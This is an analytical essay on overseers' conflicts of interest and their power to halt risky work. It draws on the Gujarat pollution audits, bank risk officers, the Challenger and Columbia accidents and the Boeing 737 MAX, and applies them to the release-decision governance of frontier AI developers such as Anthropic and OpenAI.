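The agency could instead hire two advocates. One earns *w* only if the agency extends the service, and the other only if the agency withdraws it. Each wins by finding evidence when the other doesn't, so with *x* at 0.4 a search is worth 0.24*w* to the advocate. If each search costs the searcher *K*, a prize of about 4.2*K* is enough to get both advocates to search, and their expected pay totals 2*K*. A single investigator would need a prize of 12.5*K* to search both sides and would expect to earn 6*K*, three times the advocates' total. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends this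 work, concludes that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents even when pay can depend on the information they provide.

Promoting the service becomes a problem when the promoter is also responsible for finding its dangers. Someone who earns *w* only if the service expands expects 0.4*w* from looking for its benefits alone, but 0.24*w* if they look for dangers too. The safety search therefore lowers their expected pay by 0.16*w*, and it also takes effort. An enthusiast can still argue openly for expanding the service if somebody else has good reason to argue against it and the person who decides earns the same either way.

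Beniers and colleagues assume that searchers can neither forge nor conceal evidence. That assumption is doubtful for AI systems, because the developer or operator usually holds the records. If restricted access cut a critic's chance of finding a danger from 0.4 to 0.1, the critic would need a prize four times as large to make the search worthwhile, and would still miss most dangers. Advocates may also come to believe their own side, as experts and sales agents did in the experiments on judgement, so the person deciding should not expect either advocate to concede a weak point.

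The order in which the two sides search also matters. If the enthusiast finds evidence early, the critic can no longer win the argument for withdrawal and can at best persuade the agency to leave things as they are. Beniers and colleagues show that the critic will then stop searching unless that outcome is also rewarded, but a reward for no change may go to someone who has done nothing. They propose letting one side present its case first, then setting the other side's reward in light of it. European governments do something similar when spending ministries ask for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. An AI developer could likewise finish its argument that a model is safe before a paid critic starts work on it. This would take longer or leave each side less time to search.

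### The auditors of Gujarat

The best test of these ideas comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to submit an audit to the regulator every year, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. An auditor who wanted more work therefore had a reason to pass the factory, much as an overseer with a promotional role has a reason to pass an AI system. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new audit system and left the others under the old one.

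Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within about ten days. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

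Under the old system, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Since a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without using the results to judge the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% were over it.

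The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little notice. The colleges' readings did not cluster there, though they would have if some factories had really aimed to pollute just within the law.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
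| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors under the old system had fabricated data. Fabrication is different from the unconscious bias of an expert who sincerely favours one side, and probably easier to correct, since these auditors could start telling the truth once their incentives favoured it.

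Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, including 15 of 34 in the second year. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. When the researchers also subtracted the colleges' readings to account for actual pollution levels, the difference within firms was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance, though the difference across all auditors remained clear.

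Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the proportion of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest audits probably had more effect on these plants because the regulator was more likely to act against them. It issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit.

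The size of the average reduction is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping these lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. But the researchers did not introduce them at random, and something else may have changed at the same time. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could take the money and keep inventing figures. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing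 in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

The parts of the Gujarat system also seem to depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would keep getting work even if audits were checked. If a regulator assigned the auditors but nobody checked their work, a factory could bribe whichever auditor arrived. An AI regulator that copied only one part of the system should not expect the same results.

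The reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant, including what factories spent to reduce pollution. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

The most useful part of the Gujarat experiment was a second measurement that anyone could compare with the first, and overseers of AI can't always copy it. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark, as CAISI and Epoch AI have done, but they can't measure in the same way whether a model is safe to release, so the results apply best to the parts of oversight that someone else can repeat. The results also show that hiring an outside auditor may not remove the conflict of interest. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly, and an AI developer that chooses and pays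 its own auditors would give them the same reason to be lenient.

Duflo and colleagues describe research on a similar problem inside a credit rating agency that rated complex bundles of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. Analysts were not randomly assigned to the teams, so the surveillance team may also have had more suitable staff or better information.

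### Risk officers in American banks

A bank's risk managers, like an AI company's safety team, try to limit dangerous activities that bring in money. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, investigated whether risk managers' standing within the bank mattered. They built an index of the strength of risk management at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. The index took into account whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

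Banks that scored highly on risk controls in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that later caused heavy losses. The version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* published in 2013 also found that these banks had fewer bad loans and better profits during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. So strong risk managers did not obviously cost their banks money, at least over a period that ended in a crash.

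This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because the banks chose how much standing to give their risk managers. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have been safer even if the officer had done nothing. Conversely, a bank planning to take more risks might strengthen its risk management first, which would make strong risk officers look less useful than they are.

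Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by controlling for each bank's size, profitability and corporate governance, and for how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in caution between banks. But a bank's caution can change. A new, more careful board may promote the risk officer one year and sell risky assets the next. The bank would then become safer after the promotion even if the officer had no influence. The Gujarat study ruled out this kind of explanation by choosing plants at random.

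The index also measures how much a bank paid its risk officer compared with other executives, but not what that pay was based on. High pay may show that colleagues have to take the officer seriously. But if much of that pay depends on the bank's profits, the officer has the same reason as everyone else to let a profitable risk continue.

After the 2008 financial crisis, American law required large banks to have a risk committee on the board, and the largest to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* points out that banks might comply and still regard the requirement as "nothing more than a nuisance". A risk officer appointed only to satisfy the law could be well paid, have no sales targets and report directly to the chief executive, and still be unable to stop a trade.

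## Authority: whether an overseer can stop the work

A bank's risk officer who can't stop a trade can still warn about it. For a warning to lead to a halt, the overseer needs information about the danger, a formal right to stop the work, protection from reprisal for using that right, and someone who must act on the warning or order.

A company can weaken an overseer's authority without meaning to. A shuttle attendant lacks information if the engineers report a software fault only to the project manager. A formal right to stop the shuttle is meaningless if the manager who promised to open the route on time must approve every stop. The attendant has little protection from retaliation if the same manager sets their pay, and a warning sent to the sales director may get a polite reply but no action.

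If each condition held nine times out of ten, independently, a justified stop would happen about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If one of them always held, the figure would rise to 73%. In practice the conditions tend to fail together, because one person who wants the work to continue may control what overseers learn, what they earn and who hears them. Investigators have documented such failures most fully in spaceflight and aviation.

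### The night before the *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA, whose Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. The presidential commission on the accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the launch decision from the testimony of people at both organisations.

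On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the next morning's launch would be much colder than any before it. Cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. On the coldest earlier launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), gas had leaked past a seal and blackened the grease around almost a third of the joint. But gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C), though less badly. Others on that evening's teleconference asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he couldn't.

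Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, and Joseph Kilminster, the company's booster programme manager, backed him. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, disputed Thiokol's interpretation of the data. He later accepted that he might have said the limit could delay the launch until April, though he doubted that anyone in Utah had heard him.

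At this point Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. Instead its managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. In Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, the senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then asked whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead.

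Lund had to judge whether the booster was safe as head of engineering, but he was also an executive with a customer to keep. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him, and both he and Lund remembered an unemotional discussion of the facts.

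Lund's own explanation was that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its managers found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail. Suppose losing the shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as a delay. A delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.1%, but proving that the seals will fail means showing that the chance is close to 100%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because even on *Challenger* five of them held.

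### Where the warning stopped

The people who would give the final approval to launch heard none of this. Mulloy's superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass Thiokol's concerns up to the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich. When Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich around 11:30 that night, they discussed rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes and, briefly, the ice on the launch pad, but Mulloy did not mention the argument with Thiokol. Aldrich and his superior in Washington, as well as the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center, all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director added that he would not have launched had he known, though he said this with hindsight.

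Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay after the teleconference. The NASA managers told him it was not his concern and they would pass on his views as advice.

NASA also had safety staff, but nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference. The Rogers Commission called this the "silent safety program". The chief engineer at NASA headquarters was responsible for safety and quality across the agency and had a staff of 20. Two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for 25% of his time and the other for 10%. Marshall's head of quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware.

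Mulloy could also waive the formal restriction on his own boosters. After O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a launch constraint on the boosters, which meant the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and the senior officials in charge of the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

The testimony gives no sign that anyone threatened the engineers that night, and Boisjoly accepted that managers had a right to hear engineers and then decide. The reprisals came later, when Thiokol moved Boisjoly and McDonald to other work after they testified. It restored McDonald only after members of Congress objected. These reprisals can't explain what happened on 27 January, but other engineers would have learned from them that speaking up might harm their careers.

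### How accepted risk grew

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a competing explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that over several years, engineers and managers had examined each case of O-ring damage, found a technical reason to think the joint still had a safety margin, and kept flying. Damage that would once have alarmed them came to seem normal, which made slightly worse damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the **normalization of deviance**. In her account, the managers had not knowingly broken the rules or risked the crew's lives to please anyone.

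Much of the commission's evidence fits her account. In the shuttle's first nine flights, only one of these joints had O-ring trouble. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was *Challenger*'s last, more than half had some. Boisjoly's own charts that night included the reasons why he had felt comfortable flying in normal conditions. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint, and Mulloy maintained that he had resolved the matter at the proper level. (Aldrich disagreed, because the programme's rules required managers to report critical problems to him.)

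The Rogers Commission described how NASA and Thiokol gradually came to accept the fault in Challenger's booster joint. They first failed to recognise it, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The commission also emphasised bad communication, and *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, observes that this emphasis has dominated accounts of the accident.

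The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the main problem was that the objection never reached the top, a direct line from Thiokol's engineers to the launch director might have saved the crew. If Vaughan is right, the launch director might have listened, applied the standards everyone was used to, and launched anyway. Her account also makes Lund's switch from engineer to manager less important, since engineers with no customer to please had accepted O-ring damage for years. The switch still matters, though, because Lund had broken with past practice for most of that evening and returned to it only when Mason asked him to think as a manager.

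### *Columbia* and the safety staff it paid for

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and struck its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing all seven crew members. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that this did not match reality.

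A team of engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Like Thiokol's engineers, they had to prove there was a danger, and because the shuttle programme's managers refused the request, they had to do it without the pictures that could have shown it. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting, and worried emails from other engineers never reached those managers.

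Safety staff sat on the main committees but stayed largely silent. The board said this was because they had no expertise or resources independent of the shuttle programme. The programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety offices at NASA's centres, so the safety staff's jobs depended on the managers they were supposed to check. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre's safety office, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at once. Before each launch, he had to organise an independent review of work that included his own.

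The board couldn't show that better-funded safety staff would have recognised the danger. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years, and almost everyone at NASA had come to see it as a maintenance problem. But independent staff could at least have tested how well the wing survived such impacts, as the board did after the accident.

NASA had also been warned repeatedly about the structure itself. In 1986, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office that July without that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on other programmes for money. Congress's auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA did not adopt it. In 2002, a task force proposed an independent safety body that would hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch.

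The *Columbia* board went further and recommended an independent **technical authority**, a group of engineers who would set the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. The group would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a report by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The need was clear from the waivers already in force. NASA's list of critical items had 4,222 entries whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

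To support the idea, the board pointed to organisations that already separated the two jobs. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, had helped bring the failure rate of those launches down to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the Air Force and commercial companies may have used different rockets and had different budgets, and a submarine reactor differs greatly from a space shuttle.

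### What NASA did next

At first NASA followed the recommendation fairly closely. Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) lists an independently funded authority to enforce technical requirements among NASA's changes. NASA made selected experts personally responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, or for a branch of engineering. They drew on a common fund, did not report to programme managers, and could take safety disputes to headquarters. According to NASA's plan for returning the shuttle to flight, a new engineering and safety centre also provided independent tests and reviews.

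By early 2006 a new NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, was replacing this system. He moved the technical authority into the agency's existing engineering departments and gave part of it to each project's chief engineer. These engineers answered to the directors of NASA's centres, not to programme managers, so a separate reporting line remained. The change gave decisions to people who knew the hardware well, but it also brought the authority closer to the projects it had to check.

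That June, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might again come off the tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not fight the decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went safely. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, they had put their objection directly to the person who made the decision, and he had to answer it openly. But they could not stop the launch themselves. That power belonged to Griffin, who also had to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in a few years.

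The shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about 68% even if nothing had improved.

### Boeing's authorised representatives

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, to delegate some of its inspections and approvals to private companies. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA approves a unit of company employees and agrees on the procedures they must follow. For each new aircraft, it decides which approvals to delegate. The employees then check that a part or design meets federal rules and sign on the FAA's behalf. Boeing called these employees **authorised representatives**. The FAA audits the unit and can take back delegated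 work.

The representatives' duty is to the FAA, but Boeing pays them. Under an older system, company engineers with similar powers dealt directly with FAA specialists. When the system changed, the representatives reported to Boeing managers instead.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the US House of Representatives investigation, wrote that Boeing had marketed the plane in 2014 as needing no simulator training, years before the FAA decided what training pilots required. Boeing officials asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. They also told the FAA at least twice that the software activated only far outside normal flying conditions, but it activated within normal conditions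 on both flights.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* put part of the blame for the crashes on delegation. Investigators also criticised the software's design and Boeing's production pressure. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee found that the FAA's system for overseeing Boeing created inherent conflicts of interest that had put the public at risk. In several cases, representatives had not told the FAA about possible safety problems. Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay he described as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.

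### What the representatives said about pressure

Boeing had surveyed its representatives in November 2016, before either crash. According to DeFazio and Larsen, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. BloombergQuint's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* points out that the survey covered people working on a range of airliners. The results therefore can't show how many of those working on the MAX felt pressured, or that anyone approved something unsafe as a result.

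Other answers were more reassuring. More than 80% of respondents were confident that they could address concerns about undue pressure, according to Business Insider, and they named workload and schedule as major causes. If the percentages refer to the same group, at least 9% of respondents were both confident and worried. These answers are compatible, since an engineer can know how to complain and still expect to be punished for it.

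A representative who did speak up also needed the FAA to listen. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. In one case, they overruled specialists who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. Claims Journal (2020) reported that lawmakers asked the FAA in July 2020 for the results of a staff survey about delegation. Giving the regulator final authority instead of the company would therefore not have been enough if the regulator's managers were reluctant to use it.

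### The case for delegation

The FAA delegates mainly because it lacks the people to do everything itself. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Much of this work is routine, and FAA engineers who had to approve seat fittings would have less time to review an unfamiliar flight-control system.

The knowledge of company engineers is as hard to replace as the staff themselves. Boeing's engineers know how a part behaved in earlier tests and which colleague to ask about it. Flying also became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on company engineers. This doesn't prove that delegation helped, since engines, training and air traffic control also improved, but it is evidence that company employees can be trusted to certify some things.

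These arguments support letting insiders gather the evidence and approve well-understood parts. They are weaker for a new system like MCAS, where Boeing had already made a sales promise that depended on the regulator's decision. They also don't explain why Boeing's managers needed to control the representatives' pay.

### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA a say over who joins a company's unit and assigned FAA advisers to the members. It also barred companies from preventing members from talking to the regulator. Supervisors at large-aircraft manufacturers who interfere with a member's work for the FAA can face civil penalties. Under the law, interference includes harassment and threats, and also assigning a member other duties that conflict with that work.

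The definition leaves a gap, however, because it covers only blatant or egregious words or behaviour by a supervisor, not a disappointing pay rise. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make interference and retaliation harder, but that retaliation was still possible, especially in decisions about salaries and whom to furlough first. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of Boeing's safety culture, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without reprisal.

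The FAA has since returned some powers to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. Separately, in 2019 it had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. In late September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA said this would give inspectors more time to watch how the planes were built. It could also roughly check Boeing's leniency by comparing the faults each side found in its own weeks.

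### Which condition failed

The table gives the condition of each safeguard when it mattered most. For Boeing, this means the years before the crashes.

| | *Challenger* | *Columbia* | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Failed: the objection stopped at Marshall | Failed: managers refused the pictures | Failed: test results did not reach the FAA |
| Formal right to stop | Existed, but Thiokol's managers held it and gave it up | Existed on paper, with no independent body to use it | Existed: representatives could refuse approval |
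| Protection from reprisal | No sign of threats that night | Weak: the programme paid for the safety staff | Doubtful: 29% feared the consequences of reporting pressure |
| Someone obliged to act | Failed: Marshall treated the matter as settled | Failed: managers left the engineers to prove the danger | Failed at times: FAA managers overruled specialists |

The evidence about reprisal is the weakest of the four, because people who stay silent out of fear rarely leave a record of it. The failures of information are much better documented, and in all three cases an organisation with an interest in continuing controlled what the overseers could learn or pass on. A stronger formal right to stop the work would probably have done little to prevent the *Challenger* launch, since NASA had said it would not launch against Thiokol's advice. It would have helped more to have someone on the call from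 outside Marshall and Thiokol, with no launch date to meet and a duty to tell the launch director about any unresolved objection.

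## Who can stop a model at frontier AI developers

Investigators examined the rules at NASA and Boeing only after people had died. Frontier developers publish at least an outline of their rules, so outsiders can look for similar weaknesses before an accident. But a rule that lets someone block a release provides only the formal right, which is one of the four conditions for a stop. The disputes of 2026 offer some evidence about the other three: information, protection from reprisal, and someone who must act.

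### Two approvals at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on a model's development and release after reading a Risk Report by internal experts and colleagues' criticisms of it. Under Anthropic's policy, the officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy gets enough resources, receives staff reports of possible breaches, and decides how to interpret the policy in doubtful cases.

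Jared Kaplan has been the officer since October 2024, according to NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan*. He co-founded Anthropic and is its chief science officer. He co-wrote a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and he helped develop one of Anthropic's main training methods. Few people can know more about how such models work. But his scientific reputation and Anthropic's success both depend partly on models he must be willing to stop.

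At NASA, Lawrence Mulloy could waive a restriction on the boosters he managed. Kaplan can interpret the policy but can't change it on his own, because the board must approve changes after consulting a separate trust.

The procedure has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If either can block a release, the protection added by the second approval depends on how independently they judge. Suppose each would object to 70% of unsafe releases. At least one would object to 91% of these releases if they judged independently (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), but only 70% if they always agreed. Amodei and Kaplan read the same report, co-founded the company and own similar stakes in it, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

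Other provisions make it easier for staff to object. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the officer. A complaint about the officer must also go to a member of the board. Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to people who report breaches, and it shares the full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It then replaced this with a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The company's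 leaders can therefore still stop a model but are less obliged to, so their conflicts of interest matter more.

### The board and the Trust

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the arrangement based on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. In October 2026, four of the Trust's five seats were filled. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

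The Trust can directly veto a Risk Report only when a particular argument plays a major part in the decision to go ahead: that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report. The people who write the report choose how much to rely on this argument, so they have some influence over whether the Trust gets a vote.

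Otherwise, the Trust's power is indirect. It can ask for an outside review, and it can replace directors, who could in turn replace the chief executive. But trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Replacing directors is also a slow way to stop an imminent release.

The directors have other loyalties too. The board includes Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president (Chowdhry, 2026, *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But its general counsel at the time told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue them if they didn't. He added that even the directors the Trust chooses have duties to shareholders.

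Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds partly support the second conclusion, since all four built their reputations outside AI companies. This helps them be independent, but they rely on others to explain the technical risks.

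Overseers who own no shares can still have conflicts of interest. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved from overseeing Anthropic to promoting it when he became its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026, having previously served as a trustee. His new job is to manage the company's standing with policymakers and regulators, according to Business Today's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief* (2026). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a ban on owning shares would not prevent such an influence.

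### OpenAI's advisers and its committee

The body that oversees safety at OpenAI has become more separate from the chief executive. In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee whose four leading members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) predicted that his membership could attract scrutiny, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported concerns that a panel of insiders would provide little independent oversight. That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

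OpenAI's own specialists test its models for dangerous abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, then evaluates the risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders (OpenAI, 2025). Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

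Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the release is within the company's own risk thresholds. This is a more explicit power to stop a model than Anthropic gives its Trust.

Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but only observes the company's board. An observer can hear the company's plans and ask questions without having to vote on its business. He can't vote on who runs the company, but he can still stop a model because that power comes from the committee.

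The separation is less complete because Bret Taylor chairs both boards and the Foundation owns a large stake in the company. Because of that stake, a long delay could reduce the money available for the Foundation's charitable work, which committee members may care about even if they don't gain personally.

The table shows how the two companies normally decide on a model.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
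|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts | Internal specialists |
| Who recommends | The same experts, after comments from colleagues | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can overrule them | The board, and the Trust in one situation | The board, and the Safety and Security Committee |
| What else the deciders do | One runs the company and the other is its chief science officer | The chief executive runs the company |

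### Paul Christiano's two posts

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in the same field. According to the Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, as Kolter is, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards.

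Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's CAISI, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusing himself from all evaluations prevents him from helping the government evaluate OpenAI's competitors, but CAISI loses an expert from some of its most important work. The recusal doesn't affect his work at OpenAI, where he can take part in the committee's decisions.

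In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He described these numbers as personal beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and he said his appointment was not an endorsement of the company's safety practices.

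A well-known critic on the committee may still improve the company's reputation, whatever he says about it. Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. This is a good standard for the committee too, but outsiders may be able to verify little about its most important decisions.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also leave these decisions mainly to insiders. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, company councils review its plans for models that reach dangerous levels of ability. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief scientist for advanced AI, led one of these councils. Under Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes,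 so other shareholders can't overrule him.

xAI's framework of August 2025 makes particular employees responsible for particular risks. The company now belongs to SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, also founded xAI. None of the three frameworks gives an outside body the power to stop a release.

### What a delay costs the people who decide

Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg's account of the filing. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its total, into a fund for public benefit, so it must have about 17 billion shares, and each founder must own roughly 1.4%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 48 million shares, still enough to give them a personal interest in the price. A founder may also want the gift to be as large as possible.

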